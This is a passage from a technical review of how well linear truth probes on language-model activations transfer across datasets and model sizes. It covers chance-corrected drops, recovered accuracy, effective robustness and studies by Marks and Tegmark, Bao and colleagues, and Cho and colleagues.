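The large model had a smaller chance-corrected drop than the small model when measured against the source (27% versus 40%), but a larger one when measured against the target. The difficulty of the target accounted for three quarters of the small model's drop from the source and one thirteenth of the large model's.

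The share of separation kept, now calculated as Φ⁻¹(ST)/Φ⁻¹(TT), agrees with this, at 85% for the small model and 55% for the large one. If the classes are round clusters and the cutoffs are midway between them, the learned direction is about 32° from the best target direction in the small model and 57° in the large one. Retraining on the target removes the need to assume that the classes are equally far apart in both datasets, which the same calculation against the source required.

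The small model's 14% loss is uncertain, however, because an accuracy of 0.64 on 200 test examples has a standard error of about 3 points. If the true accuracy were 0.67, the small model's loss would be 29%, and the large model's would again be smaller.

The same target dataset is 6 points harder than the source for one model and 1 point harder for the other, so a single figure for its difficulty would mislead. If researchers used the large model's 0.97 as the ceiling for both, the small model's target drop would be 35 points instead of 2. If they used 0.64 for both, the large model's target drop would be −21 points. Such gaps are likely in practice because models differ in what they have learned. For example, a dataset of rare facts is hard for a model that has not learned them and may be easy for one that has.

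Retraining can also set the ceiling too high. A retrained probe may pick up cues that exist only in the target dataset, such as wording that gives away the answers in Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons. A frozen probe that reads only truth would then show a target drop even if its direction were perfect. If a text-only classifier scores almost as well on the target as the retrained probe, the target drop is weak evidence that the learned direction failed.

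### Recovered accuracy and the best-of-many problem

Recovered accuracy is the transfer accuracy divided by a threshold, which stands for the accuracy that probes trained on the target dataset can achieve. The small model (threshold 0.64) recovers 97%, and the large model (threshold 0.97) recovers 88%.

Like the relative drop, this ratio does not correct for guessing. Coin flips would recover 78% of the small model's threshold but only 52% of the large model's. A probe that "recovers more than 80%" could therefore be nearly useless in a weak model or fairly good in a strong one.

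Researchers can set the threshold by training probes on the target dataset with each fitting method at each layer and taking the best accuracy. They then compare every frozen probe tested on that dataset with this same threshold, whatever the probe's own method and layer. If they instead compared each frozen probe only with a retrained probe from its own layer, a layer with no relevant information would have a recovered accuracy of 100%, because both probes would score 0.50.

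But the best of many scores is partly luck. Suppose researchers retrain 80 probes, one for each combination of eight fitting methods and ten layers, and pick the best using the same 200 examples they score it on. If all 80 had the same true accuracy and made independent errors, the best score would average about 0.72 for the small model, where the true accuracy is 0.64, and about 0.99 for the large one, where it is 0.97. The small model's ceiling rises more because accuracies near 0.5 are noisier and have more room to grow. The chance-corrected losses would become 45% for the small model and 29% for the large one, which would reverse the conclusion again. Real probes tested on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes, so the true inflation would be smaller.

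Choosing the best retrained probe on one set of target examples and scoring it on another prevents lucky selection from inflating its accuracy. But the best layer for the target may differ from the frozen probe's layer, in which case part of the accuracy gap between the two probes comes from the choice of layer rather than a wrong direction. Comparing the frozen probe with one retrained at the same layer isolates the loss due to its direction and cutoff. Comparing it with a probe retrained at the best layer shows how much accuracy users lose by not retraining.

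Differences in dataset difficulty can also distort a probe's average transfer score across target datasets. If a probe is trained on the dataset that other probes find hardest, its average leaves out that dataset and so looks better than theirs. Comparing two probes only on datasets that neither was trained on removes this advantage.

### When the new data contain less information

If a retrained probe scores poorly, the model may have failed to extract the answer, or the input may not contain it. The simulated studies that Garg used can distinguish these cases because we can calculate the best possible score.

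Each input was a set of 32 simulated studies of the same effect. Every study reported an estimate xᵢ and its sampling variance σᵢ², which measures the noise from its limited sample. The true effect also differed from study to study, with a variance τ² that the transformer never saw. To combine the studies well, it had to give each one a weight of

wᵢ = 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²),

which meant inferring τ² from how widely the estimates scattered. The probes read two quantities from the activations: the logarithm of the total weight, and τ² itself.

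The shift raised sampling noise's median share of a study's total variance from 31% to 71%, so the scatter of the estimates was less informative about τ². In the largest transformer, the probe's R² for τ² fell from 0.64 to 0.34, while the ceiling, the highest R² any method could reach, fell from 0.76 to 0.40. The probe's share of the range between floor and ceiling rose slightly, from 84% to 85%. The result for total weight was similar, so the activations still held about the same share of the available information.

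Another possible explanation for the total weight was that a probe might predict it from the reported variances without inferring τ², because wᵢ is close to 1/σᵢ² when sampling noise dominates. The floor measures how well those variances alone predict the total. It rose only from 0.01 to 0.09, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the falling ceiling accounts for about 82% of the lost headroom.

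Garg measured how much the activations added to a linear probe that already had the sampling variances. For total weight, this gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom for a linear probe also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the share recovered stayed at about 95%. Without dividing by the headroom, the smaller gain would have suggested that the representation was damaged.

After the shift, the R² for total weight ranged from 0.29 to 0.40 across the four larger transformers, which had 25,537 to 793,601 parameters. The floor and ceiling depend on the data, so they are the same for every model, and these scores correspond to about 53% and 82% of the headroom between them. These percentages describe only performance after the shift. To show that model size affects how much the score drops, the same calculation must also compare each model with its own score before the shift.

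The smallest transformer had an R² for total weight of only 0.28 before the shift, with a spread of ±0.20, so a drop after the shift would be hard to tell from variation between training runs. Garg excluded this model, which cuts the range of sizes from 237-fold to 31-fold.

Garg's ceiling is the most that any method could get from the input, whereas a retrained probe's accuracy measures what is available in one model's activations. Suppose a small model captures half the available information both before and after a shift, and a frozen probe recovers everything the model captured each time. The target drop is zero, but Garg's measure is 50%. The finding about the shift concerns the information in the activations, so it is not evidence that a frozen probe's direction would have transferred.

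The transformers themselves were not robust to the shift, even though the share of the headroom stayed steady. Their prediction error rose 12- to 15-fold. Before the shift, it was within 3% of the error of an ideal estimator that is given τ², but afterwards it was 2.1 to 2.6 times that estimator's error. These figures imply that the ideal estimator's own error rose about sixfold because the data were worse, and that the rest of the increase came from the models.

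For published probes on real language models, Garg could not estimate a ceiling and set it to 1, which can only lower a positive share of the headroom between floor and ceiling. Subtracting a floor still changes comparisons between model sizes. For example, Gurnee and Tegmark's probes predict the date of a news headline from Llama-2's activations, with an R² of 0.56 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter one. The floor was 0.45, the score of a predictor that sees only short letter sequences from the headline. The smaller model recovered 21% of the headroom and the larger one 54%, so a moderate difference in raw scores became a large one. For the coordinates of places around the world, the smaller model's raw score of 0.88 became 70% of the headroom, and the larger model's 0.91 became 77%.

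The headroom calculation is misleading when the floor is far below chance. Garg trained a text classifier on sentences saying that one number is larger than another and tested it on sentences saying "smaller". Its accuracy was 0.00 because every cue it had learned predicted the wrong label. With that floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, a probe that guesses at random would appear to recover half the headroom. In such cases, Garg compares the raw scores with the floor and with chance.

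### Testing only what the model knows

Another way to control for difficulty is to test probes only on facts the model demonstrably knows. Researchers can question the model first, then build true and false statements from the facts it gets right. If a probe scores poorly on those statements, missing knowledge is a less likely explanation.

The invented example shows how this relates to the target drop. Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts in the target dataset, and a retrained probe classifies statements about those correctly and guesses on the rest. Then

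TT = k + (1 − k)/2, and so k = 2·TT − 1.

The small model knows 28% of the facts and the large one 94%. If the frozen probe also guesses on unknown facts and has an accuracy of p on known ones, then

ST = k·p + (1 − k)/2.

Solving for p gives 93% in the small model and 87% in the large one. On known facts alone, the chance-corrected losses are still 14% and 26%, because k cancels. So under these assumptions, a perfect filter and a correction against the target ceiling give the same losses. If they disagree on real data, at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

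In practice, filters let through facts that a model answers correctly by chance. If the screening questions have two possible answers, the small model will answer correctly for half of the facts it hasn't learned. As a result, 64% of the facts pass its filter, but it has learned only 44% of those. The large model has learned 97% of the facts that pass its filter. The small model's test therefore contains far more unlearned facts, which lowers its scores. Asking each question in several wordings, or asking for an open-ended answer instead of a choice, reduces the problem.

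Even a perfect filter for learned facts would leave each model with a different test set. The small model's set would probably contain mostly famous facts, while the large model's would include many obscure ones. If directions transfer less well to obscure facts, the large model could look less robust only because its test is harder. Using only the facts that both models have learned makes the tests equal, but in the example this keeps at most 28% of the dataset and leaves out the facts that only one model has learned.

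The filter also removes statements that the model labels incorrectly even though its activations encode the correct label, and these may be the most important cases for a lie detector.

Filtering can also change the balance of classes. A model that tends to answer "true" will pass the filter mostly on true statements, and this skew will be stronger in some datasets than in others. In Calderon and colleagues' main question-answering test, the class balance was the same in every domain, with 20% of questions having no answer. When they let that share vary from 5% to 40%, the smaller RoBERTa's average drop changed little, from 0.9 to 0.7 points, but its worst target drop grew from 5.0 to 24.4 points. Rebalancing true and false statements after filtering avoids adding a shift in class balance to the existing shift between datasets.

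## Does a larger model transfer better than its in-distribution accuracy predicts?

Effective robustness compares a classifier's accuracy on a shifted dataset with that of other classifiers with the same in-distribution accuracy. The measure comes from image classification, where researchers could test hundreds of existing models. They plot each model as a point, with its in-distribution accuracy, a, on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the shifted dataset, t, on the vertical axis, and fit a line. A model above the line does better on the shifted dataset than its in-distribution accuracy predicts. If the shifted dataset is hard for every model, the whole line is lower, so this shared difficulty does not reduce any one model's effective robustness.

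Researchers usually fit the line on logit axes, which replace an accuracy p with log(p/(1 − p)). This stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so that going from 0.98 to 0.99 counts for as much as going from 0.50 to 0.67. If the line has slope u and intercept v, the predicted accuracy is

β(a) = σ(u·logit(a) + v),

and effective robustness, as *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* defines it, is

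ρ = t − β(a).

If the trend predicts 0.80 and the model scores 0.85, its effective robustness is 0.05.

### Moving along the trend

A larger model can have a smaller drop just because it lies further along the same trend. The three invented models below lie exactly on the line Φ⁻¹(t) = 0.7·Φ⁻¹(a). The line is drawn on probit axes, which replace p with Φ⁻¹(p) and behave much like logit axes.

| Model (invented) | In-distribution accuracy | Transfer accuracy | Absolute drop | Chance-corrected drop | Effective robustness |
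|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.70 | 0.643 | 5.7 points | 28% | 0 |
| Medium | 0.90 | 0.815 | 8.5 points | 21% | 0 |
| Large | 0.99 | 0.948 | 4.2 points | 9% | 0 |

The large model has the smallest drop on both measures, but the trend predicts the same transfer accuracy for a model of any size with an in-distribution accuracy of 0.99. The absolute drop also grows from small to medium models and shrinks from medium to large ones, so whether size seems to hurt or help depends on which models a study compares.

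Image classifiers mostly behaved like these invented models. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* fitted its trend to 78 standard models and listed results for five ResNets, image networks with 18 to 152 layers. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 69.8% in the smallest to 78.3% in the largest. Effective robustness on the newer ImageNet test set showed no trend with size. From smallest to largest, it was 0.5, 0.1, −0.8, 0.0 and 0.3 percentage points.

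In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and found the same pattern in several other image tasks. On CIFAR-10, models that differed in size, regularisation and optimisation method fell on one line (R² = 0.99). Training longer or on more examples from the same source moved models along the line but not above it.

Training on different data sometimes increased effective robustness. Four networks pretrained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.3 to 1.6 points on the newer ImageNet test set. The largest of the four was the most accurate on ImageNet but had the lowest effective robustness, so the gain seems to come from the data rather than size. More data did not always help, because a network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.2 points.

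Some shifts produce no usable trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a new hospital. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. When in-distribution accuracy predicts so little, a model's distance from a fitted line also means little.

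### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

A model's effective robustness can change a great deal during training. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned pretrained image networks and tested them after every pass through the training data. Effective robustness peaked partway through and then declined, even as accuracy kept improving on both the original and the shifted test sets. By the end of training, it had vanished on the newer ImageNet test set, but some remained on two other shifted test sets. Networks trained from random weights never had a significant amount.

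Larger pretrained networks reached higher peak robustness, so an experimenter who compared sizes at the peak would conclude that size improves robustness. Comparing fully trained networks on the newer ImageNet test set would instead show almost no effect of size.

When Andreassen and colleagues trained only the last layer of pretrained networks, which is much like training a linear probe, the networks also showed high effective robustness during training. In their results, CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, had high effective robustness when it classified ImageNet pictures using only the class names, but a linear probe trained on its activations had none. Fitting a probe to source data can therefore remove an advantage that the underlying model has, and how long researchers train the probe may affect comparisons between models.

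Early work on fine-tuned language models found no consistent effect of size. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (2022), larger models had higher average effective robustness in sentiment analysis, but not in question answering or in judging whether one sentence follows from another. Larger models had lower effective robustness when trained on short film-review excerpts and tested on full-length reviews, because they did better on the excerpts but no better on the full-length reviews. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) found that GPT models with billions of parameters were more robust than smaller models, but could not separate the effect of size from that of architecture.

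### Does success on one shifted dataset predict success on another?

If effective robustness were a general property of a model, a model above the trend on one shifted dataset would tend to be above it on others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight language models of 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, from the OPT, OLMo2 and SmolLM families. They fine-tuned each model on at most 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI, two datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another. At many points during training, they measured accuracy on the training dataset's test set and on seven other datasets for the same task.

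Accuracies on two shifted datasets usually rise together because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this shared cause, Boglioni and colleagues fitted a flexible curve that predicts accuracy on each shifted dataset from in-distribution accuracy. They subtracted the predicted accuracy from the actual accuracy to get the effective robustness at each point in training. They then measured how effective robustness correlated between pairs of datasets.

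They found no general pattern. Take SciTail, which comes from science exams, and RTE, a more general dataset. The correlations between their residuals in the three OLMo2 models were:

| Training dataset | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | −0.93 | −0.74 | 0.61 |
| SNLI | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.31 |

Across all the pairs, Boglioni and colleagues saw no sign that correlations strengthen with model size. The MNLI results alone would suggest that robustness becomes more general in larger models, but with SNLI the largest model has the weakest correlation.

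The gain in raw accuracy from a larger model also depends on the target dataset. After training on SNLI, OPT's accuracy on MNLI rose from 78.6% at 2.7 billion parameters to 86.0% at 30 billion. On PAWS, a dataset of deceptively similar sentences, both models were at chance. A study with a single target could therefore have found a clear benefit of size or none, depending on the target chosen.

We can't tell from this study whether larger models have higher effective robustness, because each curve was specific to one model and the residuals therefore average about zero at every size. The correlations also depend on how well the curves fit, and on average the curves explained only 62% of the variance. Still, the results differ between datasets, which is a good reason to test probes on several targets before concluding that a model is generally robust.

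### Fitting a trend for probes

No published probing study of language models appears to fit an accuracy trend across models and measure effective robustness against it. Mishra and colleagues report the necessary scores, but for only four models from three families. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to predict a writer's language proficiency from models of several sizes. Larger models generally gave better in-distribution scores, but on new datasets the best model changed irregularly from layer to layer. This could mean that larger models fall below the trend, but it is hard to tell without fitting one.

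To apply the method, researchers would choose a source and a target dataset and plot each model as one point, showing the frozen probe's accuracy on the source against its accuracy on the target. Each pair of datasets needs its own line, because some shifts lower accuracy more than others. Probes from forty layers of one model do not count as forty independent models, since they share weights and training data.

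A theorem by Miller and colleagues shows when to expect a straight line. Suppose the two classes form round, bell-shaped clusters. The shift multiplies the distance between them by α and their spread by γ, and also displaces them in a random direction. With many dimensions, any linear classifier trained only on the source then satisfies

Φ⁻¹(t) ≈ (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(a).

Every classifier keeps the same share of its separation, α/γ. But the theorem assumes that all the classifiers receive the same inputs, and probes on different language models receive different activations. The theorem therefore predicts one line for probes on the same model, and a second model's line could be steeper or shallower.

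The toy model of negation from earlier shows what could make the lines differ. Its activations have a general truth coordinate of size g and a coordinate of size q that reverses under negation. If the clusters are round and equally wide, a probe trained on affirmative statements keeps this share of its separation on negated ones:

(g² − q²) / (g² + q²).

With g = 2 and q = 1, the share is 60%. Doubling both makes the probe more accurate on both datasets but leaves the share at 60%, so the model moves along the line. Raising g to 3 while q stays at 1 increases the share to 80%, and the model rises above the line. We can therefore use effective robustness to distinguish a larger model whose learned direction relies more on general truth from one that only separates everything more widely.

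### Which models should define the trend?

The trend line should be fit to models other than those whose robustness is being tested. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* excluded models with extra training data or special robustness training from its fit. A study of probes on one model family could fit the line to other families, using the same probe method and the same rule for choosing a layer. These reference models need to cover the full range of in-distribution accuracy, or the line will have to be extrapolated to the largest models.

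Three or four sizes from one family cannot show whether a larger model transfers better than its in-distribution accuracy predicts. When Boglioni and colleagues trained four sizes of OPT on SNLI, the models' in-distribution accuracies, from smallest to largest, were 94.2%, 94.3%, 95.3% and 96.1%, and their accuracies on MNLI were 78.6%, 78.2%, 82.0% and 86.0%. On probit axes, a line fitted to these four points passes within 1 percentage point of each, so every model has an effective robustness near zero. A line through chance and the smallest model would instead predict 81% for the largest, giving it an effective robustness of 5 points. We cannot tell from these data which line is right, because size and in-distribution accuracy rise together.

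The statistical uncertainty is also large with so few points. A 95% confidence interval for the height of a fitted line extends 12.7 standard errors above and below the line with three points and 4.3 with four, compared with about 2 with the 78 standard image models.

Researchers could add points to the trend by training some probes on fewer examples, since smaller training sets moved image classifiers along it. They would need to check that this also holds for probes, because some ways of lowering accuracy move a model off the line. If someone replaced half of the invented large model's answers with coin flips, its in-distribution accuracy would fall to 0.745 and its transfer accuracy to 0.724. The trend predicts a transfer accuracy of 0.678, so the damaged model would have an effective robustness of 0.05. A small model that gets half the facts right in both datasets and is at chance on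 the rest could look robust for the same reason. Reporting transfer accuracy alongside effective robustness would expose the problem, since the damaged model's transfer accuracy is 22 percentage points lower than the original's.

The slope of the trend also needs checking. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that classifiers with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse under the shift. Part of their analysis concerns linear classifiers, the type most probes use. Even when the trend is sound, a model may fall below it because it never learned the facts in the target dataset, so the target drop remains useful.

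### When in-distribution accuracy is saturated

Truth probes often score close to 1.0 on their source dataset, where a few errors can move a model far along the horizontal axis. On 200 held-out examples, 4 errors give an accuracy of 0.98 and 1 error gives 0.995. From these scores, the invented trend predicts transfer accuracies of 0.925 and 0.964, so a difference of three errors changes effective robustness by 4 points. A perfect score has no finite position on logit or probit axes.

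Random error in the measured in-distribution accuracy can also bias the comparison in favour of larger models. It spreads the points horizontally and flattens the fitted line, which then predicts too low an accuracy under distribution shift for the most accurate models. If those are the largest models, they will appear more robust than they are.

More held-out examples reduce the error in measured accuracy, and harder source examples or smaller training sets for the probes can bring accuracies below the ceiling. If every model still scores near 1.0 in distribution, researchers cannot estimate how transfer accuracy changes with in-distribution accuracy. They can still compare transfer accuracies directly, but they cannot tell whether a larger model transfers better than its in-distribution accuracy predicts.

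## Do truth probes transfer better in larger models?

Three studies compare how well truth probes transfer in language models of different sizes, and each finds higher transfer scores in the larger models of at least one family. Probes on larger models often also score higher on the source dataset and when retrained on the target dataset, so a higher transfer score does not necessarily mean a smaller drop from source to target or a smaller gap from a retrained probe.

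### From number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary

The claim goes back to Marks and Tegmark, who tested LLaMA-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on five source datasets:

- statements about where cities are;
- the same statements together with their negations;
- statements that one number is larger than another;
- those statements together with "smaller than" statements;
- ordinary text whose labels record whether the last token was likely, not whether the text was true.

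They found the directions by logistic regression and difference of means. For the two datasets that pair opposite statements, they also used contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that separates the two statements in each pair without labels. They then averaged each probe's accuracy across their test datasets.

Average accuracy was higher in the larger models. For example, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison classified more than 95% of the Spanish vocabulary statements correctly in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, whichever method produced the direction. Marks and Tegmark point out that this was not guaranteed. We expect a larger model to judge statements better, but a probe trained on its activations could still have picked up something specific to numbers.

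Marks and Tegmark's results are evidence that transfer accuracy is higher in larger models, but they don't establish that the relative drop is smaller. Marks and Tegmark also trained logistic regression directly on each test dataset, which provides the ceiling needed to calculate a target drop, but they base their claim about size on the transfer accuracies alone. If probes were equally accurate on their source datasets at every model size, higher transfer accuracy would also mean a smaller drop from the source. Even then, part of the improvement could arise because larger models have probably learned more of the facts being tested. Three of the test datasets contain miscellaneous claims, some of them ambiguous or obscure.

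Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text were also accurate on the Spanish statements, but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, such as negated ones. The 95% result therefore shows that something general transferred in the two larger models, but results on negated statements are better evidence that the probes detect truth rather than likelihood.

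Some of the improvement with size depends on how researchers find the direction. In the 7-billion-parameter model, difference-of-means probes were less accurate than the other two kinds, but in the larger models all three did about equally well. A study that used only difference of means would therefore have found a larger effect of size than one that used only logistic regression.

Marks and Tegmark also leave one exception unexplained. In the 70-billion-parameter model, difference-of-means probes trained on cities and their negations performed poorly, although the same method worked well with number comparisons. The city-trained probes were about as accurate as the other methods on the Spanish statements, so the errors probably come from other test datasets. One possible cause is a misplaced cutoff, since the cutoff for these probes is always the mean of the data.

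### The same accuracy, but different effects on the model

High accuracy can hide differences between models. Marks and Tegmark used the learned directions to change whether the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models labelled Spanish vocabulary statements true or false. They added the direction to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it at the end of true ones. An effect of 0 means the answers did not change, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse.

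| Source dataset | Method | False to true, 13B → 70B | True to false, 13B → 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both number comparisons | Logistic regression | 0.07 → 0.54 | 0.13 → 1.02 |
| Both number comparisons | Difference of means | 0.26 → 0.66 | 0.53 → 1.03 |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 → 0.55 | 0.19 → 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 → 0.58 | 0.90 → 0.89 |

Probes trained on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish statements in both models. But moving activations along the logistic regression direction barely changed the smaller model's answers, while it often reversed those of the larger, 70-billion-parameter model. By this test, the direction learned from numbers transferred to Spanish vocabulary much better in the larger model. Accuracy was too close to 100% in both models to show this difference.

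The difference-of-means direction from the cities dataset, however, already worked well in the smaller model and did slightly worse in the larger one. How much scale helps therefore depends on the source dataset and the method. Two models are also too few to establish a trend.

### From plain statements to their negations

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated versions of the same statements. Both datasets contain the same facts, so a model that lacks knowledge of one should also lack knowledge of the other. The statements covered six topics: animals, cities, chemical symbols, scientific facts, inventors and Spanish vocabulary. Bao and colleagues counted a transfer as successful if AUROC was above 0.5. The number of successful topics was:

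| Model | Before post-training | Chat or Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 | 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that a consistent truth direction appears only in more capable models. They dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier argument that failures on negated statements come from the probes, because four types of probe (logistic regression, difference of means, a support vector machine and a small neural network) gave nearly the same results from Llama-2-13B-Chat onward.

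The criterion for success is very lenient. In the toy model of negation, a frozen probe keeps only 5% of its separation when the general truth coordinate is 1.05 and the reversing coordinate is 1. A probe with an in-distribution AUROC of 0.999 would then have an AUROC of about 0.56 on negated statements, and the topic would still count as a success.

A useless probe can also pass the threshold by chance. Marks and Tegmark's set of negated Spanish statements has 354 entries. If half are true, a probe that ranks them at random will have an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.56 in 95% of cases. If a model's scores on the six topics were all independent and random in this way, it would succeed on at least four topics 34% of the time, on all six 1.6% of the time, and on none 1.6% of the time. The zero for Llama-2-7B and the six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct are therefore more informative than the fours and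 the five in between.

The probe's failure on every topic suggests that the direction it learned in Llama-2-7B reverses under negation. Bao and colleagues show that the number of topics with a chance-corrected drop below 100% rose from none to six. The count does not measure how much the drops shrank, so an improvement in a topic's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.99 would leave it unchanged.

### Size, generation and post-training

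Bao and colleagues' models differ in more than size. Llama-2-7B succeeded on no topics and Llama-2-13B on four, but Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model almost the same size as Llama-2-7B, also succeeded on four. Mistral-7B, from another company, succeeded on four and marginally on a fifth. So a model with about 7 billion parameters can pass this test on most topics.

The comparisons within one generation are fairer. Without post-training, the count rose by four from Llama-2 7B to 13B, but by only one from Llama-3.1 8B to 70B. With post-training, the Llama-3.1 count rose by two. These counts are consistent with an effect of size, but the rise was larger in Llama-2, where the number of parameters less than doubled, than in Llama-3.1, where it increased about ninefold.

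The last topic is the difference between Llama-3.1-70B without post-training, which succeeds on five topics, and with it, which succeeds on six. A difference of one topic could easily be noise. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) suggests that post-training changes the truth directions for simple facts only a little. Probes from the base version of Mistral-7B classified 95.8% of city statements correctly in the Instruct version, compared with 95.9% for the Instruct version's own probes. On Spanish vocabulary, the base version's probes did better, with 88.8% against 84.1%. These results are about transfer between models, and a small change in the direction could still matter more for transfer to negated statements.

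The choice of layer may also have affected the results. Bao and colleagues chose each model's layer by the same ratio of separation to spread as Bürger and colleagues. In Llama-2-7B, this ratio had a clear peak only for the Spanish vocabulary, so the chosen layer may have been a poor one for the other five topics. In Llama-2-13B, they used layer 13. Marks and Tegmark plotted this model's activations at layer 12 and found that the axis separating true from false city statements was roughly perpendicular to the axis for negated city statements. The two axes lined up only in later layers, much as in Poulis and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Testing one layer per model may therefore partly measure how early the axes line up, and a model that fails the test at layer 12 might pass it at layer 20.

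Bao and colleagues saw a similar trend when they trained probes on simple statements and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". The probes classified these pairs better in models with greater general capability. For question answering, they tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, probes trained on simple facts generally had higher AUROCs than probes trained on MMLU itself. The target drop was therefore negative, which suggests that the probes trained on MMLU are too weak to serve as a ceiling.

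### From misconceptions to other questions

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, report enough scores to calculate drops for several model sizes within a family. Their source dataset was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model read a question with a correct or incorrect answer, and the probe predicted from the final token whether the answer was correct. Before training each probe, the researchers reduced the activations to the five directions that varied most closely with the labels.

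The paper tests the probes on SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and FEVER (claims to verify). The table gives the probes' average AUROC across the three datasets. The paper does not report the drops, but they can be calculated from its AUROCs.

| Model | In-distribution AUROC | Transfer AUROC | Relative drop | Chance-corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 0.732 | 0.500 | 32% | 100% |
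| GPT-2, 355M | 0.750 | 0.501 | 33% | 100% |
| GPT-2, 774M | 0.751 | 0.509 | 32% | 96% |
| Llama-3.2, 1B | 0.924 | 0.621 | 33% | 71% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen2, 1.5B | 0.877 | 0.532 | 39% | 92% |
| Qwen2, 7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 27% | 60% |

Because of the floor effect, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 look equally robust when measured by relative drop, although GPT-2's probes lost nearly all of their margin over chance and Llama-3.2's kept about 30% of theirs.

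In all three families, the largest model has a higher transfer score, though not always by much, but only Qwen2 has a clearly smaller drop from in-distribution to transfer. In Llama-3.2, the transfer score rose by 2.7 points and the in-distribution score by 4.6, so the absolute drop grew. The chance-corrected drop shrank by 3 points, but the share of separation kept also fell, from about 22% to 20%. These results give little evidence that the larger Llama model is more robust.

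A high in-distribution score did not guarantee good transfer. The probe for Mistral-7B had an in-distribution AUROC of 0.930 but a transfer AUROC of 0.394, far below that of the similarly sized Qwen2. The estimate of this gap is imprecise because the Mistral probe's results varied widely between random seeds, with a standard deviation of about 0.20. Still, differences between model families can easily be larger than the effect of size within one.

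### A closer look at Qwen2

The apparent improvement in Qwen2 is much smaller in Cho and colleagues' separate results for each dataset. There the smaller model has an average transfer AUROC of 0.647 instead of 0.532, and the larger one has 0.693 instead of 0.660, so the gain from size is 4.6 points rather than 12.8. The separate results also include the AUROCs of probes trained on each target, which are needed to calculate the target drop. Each cell gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model first and the 7-billion-parameter model second.

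| Target dataset | Transfer AUROC | Retrained AUROC | Target drop | Chance-corrected loss against the target ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.607 → 0.676 | 0.883 → 0.953 | 27.6 → 27.7 points | 72% → 61% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.574 → 0.682 | 0.819 → 0.897 | 24.5 → 21.5 points | 77% → 54% |
| FEVER | 0.759 → 0.720 | 0.898 → 0.934 | 13.9 → 21.4 points | 35% → 49% |

The target drop did not change on SciQ, because the frozen and retrained probes improved by the same amount. It shrank on CommonsenseQA and grew on FEVER. The average drop across the three datasets was 22.0 points in the smaller model and 23.5 in the larger one.

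After correcting for chance, the average loss is smaller in the larger model, at 55% compared with 60%. But in both models, the frozen probes kept about 34% of the separation that the retrained probes achieved. By this measure, the larger Qwen2 separates correct from incorrect answers more widely on every dataset, which helps its frozen probes, but the learned direction does not transfer any better.

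Even the result on FEVER is uncertain. In another experiment with the same 7-billion-parameter model, Cho and colleagues' five-direction probe scored 0.79 on FEVER instead of 0.720. That difference is almost twice the difference in score between the two model sizes. Transfer in this experiment was also sensitive to the number of directions. A probe that used all 3,584 numbers in the activation vector scored 0.50 on SciQ and 0.47 on CommonsenseQA, while the five-direction probe scored 0.64 and 0.61.

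Cho and colleagues left a fifth dataset, HaluEval, out of their averages because its format is very different. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs well below 0.5 on HaluEval in most models, including 0.325 in the smaller Qwen2 and 0.237 in the larger. Including HaluEval reduces the larger Qwen2's advantage in average transfer AUROC from 4.6 points to 1.3.

There is a good argument for leaving HaluEval out. Probes trained on it reached an AUROC of at least 0.977 in all six models with separate results, including the smallest GPT-2, where the AUROC on SciQ was only 0.579. The two classes in HaluEval therefore probably differ in some way that is much easier to detect than correctness. When classes are that far apart, a low AUROC may arise by chance, so the larger model's lower score is weak evidence of worse transfer.

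### Training on several datasets

Probes transferred much better when Cho and colleagues trained them jointly on three datasets and tested them on a fourth. Average AUROC was 0.848 in the smaller Qwen2 model and 0.905 in the larger. In Llama-3.2, it was 0.729 at 1 billion parameters and 0.799 at 3 billion. The GPT-2 models gained little, with averages of 0.503 in the smallest and 0.561 in the largest.

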